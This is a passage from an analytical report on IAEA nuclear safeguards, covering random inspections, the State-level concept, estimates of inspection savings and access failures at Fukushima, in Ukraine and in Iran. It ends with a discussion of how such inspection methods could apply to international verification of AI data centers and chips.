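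A State has some influence over how unpredictable its inspections are, because the IAEA's ability to use a measure depends partly on the State and the operator. Before introducing mailbox declarations or a random inspection scheme, the IAEA consults the State about whether the measure can work there. If the State cannot support it, the IAEA chooses another. In 2014, short-notice inspection schemes covered 46 facilities in 13 States, and arrangements for unannounced inspections covered 50 facilities in 23 States.

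Cooperation has a narrow definition. For the State, it means submitting complete reports on time, giving inspectors access, answering questions, accepting inspectors and issuing their visas, and respecting their legal privileges. The IAEA has to give proper notice and report its inspection results on time. A State's foreign policy and IAEA voting record are not supposed to matter. But cooperation can affect how often inspectors come and how much they check, so critics had reason to ask who would judge it.

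### Choosing places for complementary access

Complementary access, the wider access that States grant under an additional protocol, has its own selection rule. The Model Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA from mechanically or systematically verifying a State's additional declarations. For example, the IAEA cannot schedule a visit to every declared building every three years.

The IAEA has to be selective about where it visits, and the grounds for a visit depend on the place. On nuclear sites and at uranium mines, it may choose places to visit to help assure itself that the State has no undeclared material or activities there, even if it has found nothing suspicious. At a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory that does fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, it needs a question or inconsistency to resolve. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are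 already on a nuclear site for another visit, the notice for another building there can be two hours, or less in exceptional cases.

Path analysis helps the IAEA decide where this access would be most useful. In the spent-fuel example, a building with chemical equipment and strong ventilation near the research reactor would be more useful to inspect than a canteen. Drawing a few buildings at random could also count as selective, but drawing so many that inspectors saw most of the site every year would be hard to distinguish from systematic verification. The rule limits the burden on States but leaves many declarations unchecked on site.

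### Lists that nuclear-weapon States offer

The five nuclear-weapon States under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) do not have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Each has a voluntary offer agreement, under which it gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities. The IAEA then selects facilities, or parts of them, from the list.

The IAEA selects very few facilities in the five States. JAEA's *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明*, a summary of the IAEA's yearly Safeguards Statement, gives a total of ten for 2024, the same as for 2023. It does not give separate figures for the United States or China, or the number of facilities either has offered. The IAEA's selection in the United States includes plutonium, and in 2021 the United States asked the IAEA to consider safeguarding that plutonium during its disposal in an underground repository.

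Because the State decides what goes on the list, inspections at the selected facilities provide no assurance about the facilities it leaves out, even if the IAEA selects from the list at random. The IAEA therefore aims only to detect any withdrawal of nuclear material from a selected facility that breaches the agreement. For 2024, it concluded that the material under safeguards in the selected facilities had either remained in peaceful activities or been withdrawn as the agreements permit.

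For the nuclear-weapon States, the IAEA uses a diversion path analysis, which covers only the ways a State could remove material from a selected facility. At an enrichment plant, for example, the State could remove natural uranium feed, enriched product, depleted tails or gas from the process itself. The IAEA does not carry out an acquisition path analysis for these States because it has no mandate to look for undeclared material across the country. It uses a similar diversion analysis for India, Israel and Pakistan, where safeguards apply only to specified items. By June 2024, two of the nuclear-weapon States had State-level approaches.

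All five nuclear-weapon States also have additional protocols. Information from these, such as reports of exports or joint research, can help the IAEA check what other States have declared. Such information may be more useful for non-proliferation than a visit to one more power reactor in one of the five.

### The dispute over discrimination

In 2012, the IAEA's General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its member States, asked for a report on the State-level concept. The IAEA responded with *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), but many governments still had questions. The IAEA held six technical meetings with them between January and July 2014 and then issued its supplementary document.

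Russia was the most prominent critic. Under uniform criteria, a government could see that its reactor was treated the same as its neighbor's. Tailored plans depend on IAEA officials' assessments of how capable and cooperative each State is, and a government that receives more visits than its neighbor may never learn exactly why. Russia and other critics feared that political preferences would influence these assessments. They also worried that a few governments with large spy agencies could supply information that directed inspectors toward their rivals.

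The IAEA Secretariat, its permanent staff, replied that it would use the same procedures for all States with the same type of agreement. It would consider only the six factors, which exclude political considerations, and would assess them objectively. The new plans would give neither side new rights or obligations. The Secretariat aimed to use effort better within each State, not to move effort from one group of States to another.

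The point about rights is correct but does not answer the main worry, which is that two States with identical agreements could receive very different numbers of inspections. The IAEA can inspect far less than the legal maximum, so it could treat the two States this differently without exceeding its rights in either.

The claim of objectivity is stronger for some factors than for others. Anyone with the records can check whether a report arrived late, but competent engineers can disagree about how quickly a country could build a hidden reprocessing plant. Standard times, which the IAEA developed with help from experts from Russia, Brazil and elsewhere, reduce the room for disagreement. The IAEA now describes its results as consistent and reproducible. Its four-year project to improve consistency suggests that the earlier analyses varied more than they should have, though inconsistency is not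 evidence of political bias.

The revised method also gives the IAEA a clearer definition of fair treatment. It sets detection goals according to a State's technical capabilities, its safeguards agreement and the IAEA's conclusion about the State, which the IAEA says allows it to "differentiate between States without discrimination". Equal treatment then means applying the same rule to similar paths, even if the number of visits differs. This is more sensible than giving every reactor the same number of visits, but a government can be sure it is treated equally only if it can see how the IAEA applied the rule to other States.

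Intelligence is harder to deal with, because limiting the factors to six does not stop it from influencing inspections. The yearly State evaluation also determines what inspectors do, and it uses all relevant information, including tips from other governments. A tip about a hidden plant could therefore lead to more visits without changing the assessment of any factor.

The IAEA replies that such information makes up a very small part of what it receives. States with comprehensive or voluntary offer agreements send about 700,000 accounting entries a year, compared with around 150 reports of refused nuclear-related purchase requests. But one credible tip can affect an inspection plan more than thousands of routine entries. A more convincing safeguard is that the IAEA checks outside information and raises it with the State concerned before doing anything else. It reports that some tips lacked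 credibility and others were accurate. Excluding intelligence would protect States from false accusations but would also make undeclared plants harder to find, and finding them was a main purpose of the reforms after Iraq.

The IAEA says the General Conference welcomed the Secretariat's "important assurances" in 2014 and 2015. In its June 2026 statement, the European Union backed the State-level concept and said it looked forward to further information as the IAEA develops it.

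### What outsiders can check

A government can check part of how the IAEA treats it. The IAEA consults the government while developing its plan, particularly about inspections and the factors that affect them, and agrees on practical arrangements in advance. But the government does not see the plans for other States, so it cannot compare them with its own to check for discrimination. It may know that it receives eight visits a year, but not whether a State with similar paths receives four or twelve.

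Inside the IAEA, several levels of senior managers and a committee review each plan before the head of the Department of Safeguards approves it. This should catch careless work and make it harder for one country officer to act on a grudge. But the reviewers all belong to the department that wrote the plan, so their review does little to reassure a government that distrusts the department.

The IAEA has published the three time categories, the general rules and the number of State-level approaches, but its detailed yearly report to the Board is restricted. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019), for instance, is marked "For official use only". Part of each report normally becomes public. In June 2026, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna asked for the release of the Safeguards Statement for 2025 and its background section in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026),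 and the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna supported a partial release in *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*.

An independent analyst could use public information about reactors, hot cells and industry to work out which States have the shortest paths. To compare that ranking with actual inspections, the analyst would need inspection figures for each State. Some governments publish a few of these, such as Japan's share of IAEA inspection days, but a few national figures are not enough to tell whether the IAEA treats similar States alike.

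The IAEA has good reason to keep the full plans confidential. A plan listing the frequency and intensity of checks at every facility would show a State where it was least likely to be caught, and could reveal commercial or security information. The IAEA could still publish the average inspection effort for each combination of path length and material type, without naming States. Governments could then compare the inspection effort in their own States with the average for similar paths, and ask for an explanation if the difference was large.

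## What integrated safeguards saved, and what happens when access fails

The IAEA publishes yearly totals of its inspection effort, but not figures for each State. In 2024, a safeguards researcher used the totals for 1980 to 2022 to estimate how much work integrated safeguards had saved. The researcher used linear regression to estimate how the number of person-days of inspection in a year changes with one variable while the others stay fixed.

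The full model had eight explanatory variables. Four stood for demand on inspectors: the significant quantities under safeguards, and the numbers of facilities, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and additional protocols in force. Three stood for innovations that might save work: the number of States under integrated safeguards, the number of remote data streams reaching the IAEA, and voluntary funding from member States. The last was the calendar year, to allow for general growth.

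With the other variables held fixed, each additional State under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer person-days a year. The result was highly statistically significant, and it remained so in a smaller model that included only integrated safeguards, additional protocols and the year. The researcher then repeated the full analysis with the number of inspections as the outcome.

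| Variable | Effect on person-days | Effect on number of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| States under integrated safeguards | About −176 each | Not significant |
| Additional protocols in force | Increase of similar size | Decrease |
| Remote data streams | About +2.5 each | Not significant |
| Voluntary funding | Not significant | Not significant |

### How far to trust the 176

Multiplying the model's saving per State by the 69 States under integrated safeguards in 2022 gives a total saving of about 12,000 person-days a year. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent a little over 14,000 calendar days in the field. The units differ somewhat, but without integrated safeguards the IAEA would apparently have needed nearly twice its present field effort.

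The figure for additional protocols is even harder to believe. By March 2024, 142 were in force. If each added even 150 person-days a year, together they would add about 21,000, more than all the time inspectors now spend in the field. Many of the States with these protocols have little or no nuclear material to inspect.

A likely cause is that the effects of the two variables are hard to separate. A State needs an additional protocol before it can have integrated safeguards, and both numbers have climbed since the late 1990s. When two variables rise together, a regression can give one a large positive effect and the other a large negative effect, even though only their combined effect is well established. Including the calendar year removes a steady trend but doesn't solve this problem. The regression also has only 43 years of data for eight variables, and the researcher filled single missing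 values with the average of the years on either side.

In the regression, each remote data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days, or almost 4,500 for the 1,790 streams in 2022. Remote data transfer should reduce person-days, because it lets IAEA staff in Vienna review recordings that inspectors used to review at the plant. The IAEA estimated that it saved about 277 person-days in 2010. The researcher suggests that inspectors may have spent the time they saved on other fieldwork. Or the IAEA may install the most instruments at plants that need the most inspection anyway. Non-random selection could also affect the estimate for integrated safeguards, since the IAEA didn't choose those States at random either.

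Integrated safeguards did reduce the number of inspections, by about 10 a year for each State, in a model that left out additional protocols and all the other measures of demand. But that model explained little of the variation, and its estimate is unreliable because it omitted the main causes of the workload. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the saving of 176 person-days, since together they imply almost 18 person-days for each inspection avoided. Even the old interim visits to the plutonium fuel plant at Tokai took only 14 person-days.

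Estimates by people who looked at the inspections themselves are much lower. In 2004, Xerri and Nackaerts estimated that the total saving was around 5% of person-days, with a saving of around 20% at reactors and plants making low-enriched uranium fuel. If there were no savings elsewhere, these facilities must have accounted for about a quarter of all inspection effort. It makes sense that the savings would be concentrated there, because these facilities hold the kinds of material for which the IAEA relaxed its timeliness goals. In 2022, Cooley and colleagues estimated that ending quarterly visits to light water reactors had saved "several hundred days of inspection".

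Five percent of 14,000 days is 700, which is consistent with several hundred and far below 12,000. The 2004 estimate may be too low, since Japan only began the change that September and visits to its reactors later fell by at least 40%. Still, the saving was probably closer to hundreds of person-days a year than to 12,000. The regression supports the direction of the effect, which has an obvious mechanism, but its figure of 176 person-days is no use for predicting what the next State would save, because a State with one small research reactor may not receive that much inspection in a decade.

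Person-days also exclude the work of analysts in Vienna, which increases when the IAEA relies on satellite images, remote data and State-level approaches. The IAEA usually scrutinizes a State more closely for several years before drawing the broader conclusion, so the savings come after a period of extra work.

### The present workload

By 2024, integrated safeguards covered 71 of the 75 States with the broader conclusion, according to JAEA. The IAEA's total fieldwork has hardly changed in recent years. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2023, and gives the same rounded figures for 2024. Its roughly 270 inspectors averaged about 52 calendar days each in 2023, based on a total that Nuclear Engineering International quotes from Massimo Aparo, the IAEA's head of safeguards.

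Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 States in 2025. The agency also collected nearly 1,000 samples, checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought more than 2,800 satellite images. It checked about eight seals for every field verification, so much of its work is evidently confirming that nothing has happened since the last visit.

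### Evidence on effectiveness

Inspecting less always saves effort, so the savings matter only if the remaining inspections would still catch a violation. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, as of 2019 nobody had detected a meaningful diversion of declared material at any safeguarded facility, by random inspection or otherwise. So no random inspection under integrated safeguards had provided the most obvious evidence, by catching a diversion.

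That record is weak evidence of how good the inspections are, because either good behavior or weak inspection could produce it. If three States had each diverted material and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching none would be 12.5%, so a clean record would be some evidence against three diversions. With only a 20% chance each time, inspectors would miss all three 51% of the time. If no State had diverted anything, the record would be clean however good or bad the inspections were.

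The choice of States makes the record even less informative. The IAEA applies integrated safeguards only in States for which it has drawn the broader conclusion, and a State would lose that conclusion if inspectors found a diversion. These are therefore the States the IAEA already had most reason to trust, and we would expect few violations among them under any inspection system.

The most troublesome cases also mostly involved things that random visits to declared facilities cannot test. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on June 12, 2025, it cited Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. Inspectors on the surprise visit to Fordow in 2023 did find an undeclared change, but not a diversion.

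A direct test would need planted violations. With the operator's agreement, an inspectorate could place a few dummy assemblies among real ones and see how often a team that didn't know about them found them. The 1993 trial in South Carolina included no such test. Without one, the case for random inspection rests on calculated detection probabilities, which assume that inspectors can get into whichever facility they draw.

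### Fukushima after March 2011

Japan had been under integrated safeguards for more than six years when the earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station. The site had six reactors and two spent-fuel stores, with 14,633 fuel assemblies in all. *Responding to Evolving Safeguards Challenges at Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Murray, Persin and colleagues, 2021) describes the regime before the accident as a yearly inventory check at each facility plus random interim inspections.

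Radiation and wreckage then kept inspectors out completely. The power failure also stopped the IAEA's cameras, and nobody could reach the seals on the reactor cores. This did more damage than the missed visits, because the IAEA lost its "continuity of knowledge" about the fuel. It could no longer rely on its earlier measurements and had to verify the fuel again.

For each facility, the IAEA recorded an anomaly, its formal category for an unusual condition that limits what it can conclude. It worked out how somebody might divert material under these conditions and carried out extra inspections, design checks and complementary access elsewhere in Japan to cover those possibilities. It also monitored the site using satellite images and published information.

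Inspectors first returned in October 2011, about seven months after the accident. They could enter only the two least damaged reactors and the two stores, where they installed new cameras and replaced seals. They could not yet verify the fuel because the cranes and fuel-handling machines they needed were out of action.

| Fuel | Share of site | Position by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Units 5 and 6 and both stores | About 70% | All verified again within four years |
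| Storage pools of Units 1 to 4 | About 20% | Units 3 and 4 done, Units 1 and 2 waiting |
| Melted cores of Units 1 to 3 | About 10% | None verified |

By then the IAEA had re-verified over 80% of the assemblies. Progress depended on the operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which had to build new covers and lifting equipment before it could move fuel out of the damaged buildings. Some assemblies came out bent or covered in rubble. Inspectors normally confirm spent fuel by the faint blue light it produces in water, but debris hid the light from some assemblies, so they measured the radiation instead. Deposits hid the serial numbers on some fresh assemblies.

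Yearly inventory checks and random interim inspections resumed at the undamaged facilities. At the damaged reactors, the IAEA adds frequent short-notice visits to its constant surveillance. All of this relied on cooperation from the government and the operator. Since 2012, both have worked with the IAEA in a joint task force and given it advance information about work on the site.

The radiation that kept inspectors out of the damaged buildings also made it very hard for anyone else to remove fuel from them. An unverified fuel pool is less worrying if the operator cannot reach it than if the operator works there every day. During the pandemic, by contrast, inspectors had trouble traveling but plants continued to operate, so operators could still reach their fuel.

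### The pandemic and Ukraine

During the pandemic, some inspectors drove across Europe to reach facilities, and the IAEA chartered private flights. In 2021, quarantine added 2,136 calendar days to inspectors' time in the field, over 14% of the year's total. That is three times the 700 days that a 5% saving would represent, though inspectors could not inspect while in quarantine.

Quarantine also weakens surprise. If an inspector has to spend ten days in a hotel before visiting a plant, the State has ten days' notice that a visit is likely, even if the safeguards agreement allows shorter notice. A State with many facilities may still not know which one the inspector will choose. Using inspectors who already live in the country or region, such as those at the IAEA's regional office in Tokyo, can reduce both the delay and the warning.

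Remote data streams kept supplying part of the safeguards record while travel was difficult, and later at nuclear facilities in Ukraine. In Ukraine, they were not enough to preserve the broader conclusion. The EU's statement on the results for 2025 regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw it, because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The IAEA still drew its more limited conclusion for Ukraine and found no sign of a proliferation concern. A State can therefore lose its claim to lighter inspection without doing anything wrong. This rule is right, even if it seems unfair to Ukraine, because the broader conclusion is supposed to cover all the nuclear material in a State.

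### Iran since June 2025

Iran's case shows what happens to any inspection plan when a State keeps inspectors out, but it is not a test of integrated safeguards, which do not apply there. Iran has never brought its additional protocol into force and stopped applying it provisionally in February 2021, so the IAEA cannot draw the broader conclusion that integrated safeguards require.

On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to see it on June 13, but Israel began its attacks that morning. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on June 22. The IAEA stopped its work and withdrew its inspectors. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

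Inspectors regained some access when they returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August, and in September the two sides agreed on procedures for all declared facilities. Iran ended that agreement on November 20, after the Board passed a resolution asking for more reports on its uranium. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had not affected. The thirteenth, a power plant in early construction, held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not entered any of the nine affected facilities, which included all four enrichment plants.

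New American and Israeli attacks on February 28 halted inspections again. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records an inspection at Bushehr on June 1–3 but no access anywhere else since the attacks. In June, the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. According to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026), IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi read the accord as requiring inspections, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them. Grossi wanted inspectors to start by checking whether the seals on previously verified material were intact and whether any material was missing.

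They had not been able to do so by November 13, when the IAEA sent its latest report to member States. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but still had no access to the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the IAEA does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. At a Board meeting on November 19, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

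The most serious gap is in checks on uranium enriched up to 60%. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the attacks began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. If all of it were enriched to 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. By mid-November 2026, the IAEA had been unable to check the stock for 17 months, while its timeliness goal is one month.

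Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026, the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles carried. People in Iran could evidently get close to the material while inspectors could not, whereas at Fukushima in 2011 even the operator could not.

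Iran argues that attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections legally untenable and impracticable. It also worries that information about its program could leak. A government that learned where the uranium was could bomb it. The IAEA replied that Iran's legal duties apply even if the threats continue, and offered to discuss special arrangements for the damaged sites. For the new enrichment plant, it offered to examine the design information in Tehran before visiting the site, but Iran would still have had to disclose details of a plant whose location it may want to keep secret.

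The number of completed visits makes the situation in Iran before the February attacks look better than it was. Inspectors had visited 12 of the country's 22 declared facilities, or 55%, a far larger share than the one in five Japanese reactors drawn for an interim inspection. But Iran decided which facilities they could enter, so good results at those 12 were no evidence about the enrichment plants.

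If the IAEA had instead drawn five of the 22 facilities at random, it would have had a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the nine closed ones. If inspectors replaced every closed facility they drew with an open one, they could complete all five visits and report no problems, even though the State had removed nine facilities from the draw. An inspectorate therefore has to record a refused visit as a failed check and keep asking for access to that facility. It can also visit another facility, but that visit does not replace the refused one.

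## How AI data centers differ from nuclear facilities

Iran is obliged by agreement to let inspectors in, but as of early December 2026, no international agreement obliges any country to open its AI data centers to inspectors. The IAEA's experience can therefore only inform proposals for inspecting them.

An AI data center houses specialized chips, often many thousands, that do two main kinds of work. Training produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and can take months. Inference is the use of a finished model, for example to answer questions. Most proposals for international rules concern large training runs, and some also cover large-scale inference.

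*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) breaks down what a government would want to know about another country: whether the declared models came from the training runs the developer described, whether they pass the tests the rules require, whether any work at known data centers has gone undeclared, and whether anyone is running a hidden data center. An inspectorate that visits declared sites cannot answer the last question. Its basic job would be to check that the declared chips are present. Under some proposals, it would also check that the operator uses them only as declared, which is much harder.

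### Where governments stood in late 2026

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on risks and benefits in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). An incident channel lets one government ask the other what happened, but gives it no way to check the answer. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

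At a summit in Barbados on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to evaluate and verify risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. But testers can examine a finished model without entering a data center, so governments could meet his deadline without agreeing to any inspections.

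The idea of an IAEA for AI dates from 2023, when its supporters included Guterres and the Pope. IAEA head Rafael Grossi opposed global control of AI in an interview reported in RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026). Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). In the United States, leading technology executives whom Trump brought together in September signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

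### Proposals for on-site inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. Trial audits of data centers are the last of five phases, after model testing, cooperation between national AI safety institutes, agreed standards and remote monitoring. The auditors would check the chips' monitoring features for tampering. Belfield notes that the IAEA also began modestly, with rules for research reactors and small power reactors.

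Critics of the comparison object that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence about the danger, that training needs huge, visible facilities even if the product is a file, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favorable. The point about facilities holds as long as training needs large sites, but it doesn't apply to finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy.

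*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers ten verification methods, including data-center inspections. Unlike satellite images or customs records, inspections require the inspected country's consent. Inspectors could judge a site's size and check its hardware, but Wasil and colleagues think that detecting a forbidden training run would probably require chips that keep activity logs.

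*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes what inspectors might do during a visit. They would pick serial numbers at random from the operator's list and ask staff to produce those chips. They would also count the chips in the server rooms, look for chips in rooms that should have none, and watch the exits to stop anyone from carrying chips out. They would check another random sample for tampering. Baker suggests making many of these visits at random times and on short notice, as the IAEA does.

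Baker's rough cost estimate starts from the roughly 2,900 inspections a year that the IAEA carried out in 2019 and 2020. Estimates in 2023 put the number of large data centers at 100 to 1,000, and presumably far fewer had advanced AI chips. Even with 1,000 sites, 2,900 inspections would allow nearly three visits a year to each. Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, but "roughly similar" covers anything up to ten times as much, equivalent to 29,000 inspections a year.

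*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor AI hardware or enforce rules on it. Physical inspection is among the few that an inspectorate could use today, but it takes a lot of labor and leaves sites unwatched between visits. The most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception.

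### How many chips, and how soon

The IAEA plans its inspections around a significant quantity and a timeliness goal for each material. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent of either for AI, though some laws and proposals contain figures that could serve as starting points.

| Source | Quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | 10,000 to 100,000 chips | One year |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips | Multiple months |
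| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ operations in training | None |
| Threshold that Belfield saw emerging as a standard | 10²⁶ operations in training | None |

A limit on operations applies however many chips share the work, but it does not tell inspectors how quickly a violation could happen. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

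10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × number of chips) seconds

This comes to 289 days with 10,000 chips, 29 days with 100,000 and 3 days with a million. The conversion time for nuclear material depends on its type and form, so the IAEA can use one deadline for all fresh plutonium. For chips, the time depends on how many are used together, so larger sites would need shorter deadlines.

Wasil and colleagues want violations to be detected before a country gains any meaningful unauthorized advantage. Somebody would still have to turn that aim into a number of days, and the deadline should probably fall before training ends. Inspectors who discover missing plutonium a little late may still be able to stop a bomb from being built, but seizing the chips will not undo the violation once a developer has finished a model and copied it.

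These choices also determine the workload. Baker calculates the number of chips to examine each year as

n = F × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips in existence, M the number a violation would need, p the desired detection probability, and F the number of times a year that inspectors repeat the check. For a 90% chance of detection, Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, a deliberately high figure, and one round of checks a year. Inspectors then have to examine 58,000 chips if a violation needs 100,000, or 580,000 if it needs 10,000. With 10 million chips in existence and a violation that needs 10,000, they would have to examine only about 2,300. But if the violation takes a month instead of a year, they need twelve rounds, or about 27,600 checks.

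All these figures assume that inspectors sample from the full set of declared chips. If inspectors visit only some sites, a State can confine its violation to one site and hope that they visit others, as it could with 20 similar reactors.

Ansari doubts that a fixed threshold would stay useful, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less computation, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink. Developers can also improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, which typically takes less than 1% of the computation used to train it. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its threshold regularly, which the IAEA has not had to do with its significant quantity.

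Any figure will also be partly political. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The IAEA's quantities and detection probabilities also involve judgment, so an AI inspectorate could reasonably start with rough figures.

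### Counting chips

The item counting used in nuclear inspections transfers well to AI chips. A chip with a serial number, like a fuel assembly, is either present or missing, so a site's records should match the chips there exactly. A register could follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants made the more advanced chips, according to Ansari. Belfield adds that one to three companies control each of many steps in the supply chain, while each of the dual-use goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A complete initial list may therefore be easier to compile for chips than for nuclear material, although chips sold before the register began would still have to be traced.

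Chips are harder to track than nuclear material once they leave the factory, because they are not radioactive and radiation detectors at borders cannot pick them up. As with fuel assemblies, a State could lend chips from one data center to another before an inspection, and short notice and checks at both sites help against this too. Baker suggests a minimum stay for chips at each site, modelled on the holding periods used with mailbox declarations, so that an operator cannot always claim that the chips an inspector asks for have just left.

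One new way to check a chip's location has no close nuclear counterpart. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. A signal cannot travel more than 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is within 150 kilometers of the server. Ansari considers a software version feasible in the near term. It could detect chips moved abroad but not chips moved to the building next door, so inspectors would still have to visit.

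Chips also lose their value with age, unlike plutonium, so an inspectorate could require an operator to store old chips until they are obsolete instead of watching the operator destroy them.

### Checking what the chips do

Belfield compares monitoring a training run to monitoring centrifuge enrichment. Chips that serve customers can also train a forbidden model, so an operator can misuse a data center, like an enrichment plant, while every declared item is in place.

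The IAEA's method for inspecting cascade halls would largely fail in a server room. Two hours' notice works at an enrichment plant because rearranging the pipes takes much longer and uranium particles may remain for months. A data-center operator can stop a program in the time it takes an inspector to walk from the gate, and the room will look the same. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so even if the visit is random and unannounced, the operator can resume the work when the inspector leaves and lose only a few hours of computing.

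Inspectors therefore need a record that the operator cannot change. In one proposal that Ansari describes, the chips regularly save a snapshot of the model's weights and compute a short code from it that would reveal any later change. Inspectors collect these logs from a random sample of chips and compare them with the developer's account of the training. Because this evidence remains available until inspectors arrive, random visits become useful again.

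Nobody can do this reliably yet. Ansari cites estimates that chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, expects that if governents agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to turn data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites. Checking that a data center is off would be far easier, because inspectors could seal its power supply. As with sealed fuel casks, even a visit announced a week ahead could then find a broken seal.

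In the meantime, inspectors could use cruder methods. Power meters show whether a site is busy but cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Researchers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested this against operators who disguise their work. If the method wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate jobs, inspectors would have to clear up 50 false alarms for every 1,000 such jobs.

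Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of the layers consists of routine inspections, but inspectors could help install the devices and check them for tampering. Whistleblower programs and interviews need little new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

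Secrecy is a further obstacle. Records detailed enough to expose a forbidden training run may also reveal how a company trains its models. Daley argues that better analysis makes this worse, because tools that detect more violations also extract more secrets from the same data. Managed access can keep an inspector away from a secret machine, but it helps less when the secret is in the logs the inspector needs to read. One proposed remedy is to run the checks on a separate computer cluster that both sides trust.

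### Large and small sites

Baker cites a dataset in which the 500th most powerful data center has 0.16% of the computing power of the most powerful one. If the largest site had a million chips of the kind assumed above, the 500th would have the equivalent of 1,600. A training run that takes the largest site three days would take the 500th about five years.

An inspectorate that gave large and small AI data centers the same chance of a visit would waste much of its effort. Japan's inspection lottery works because the reactors in it are alike. An AI inspectorate could group sites by size or give larger ones a higher chance of selection, though that chance need not rise in proportion to size. For example, the IAEA's legal limit on inspection days at large plutonium plants rises with the square root of their stock or throughput, so a plant with 625 times the throughput can be inspected for up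 to 25 times as many days.

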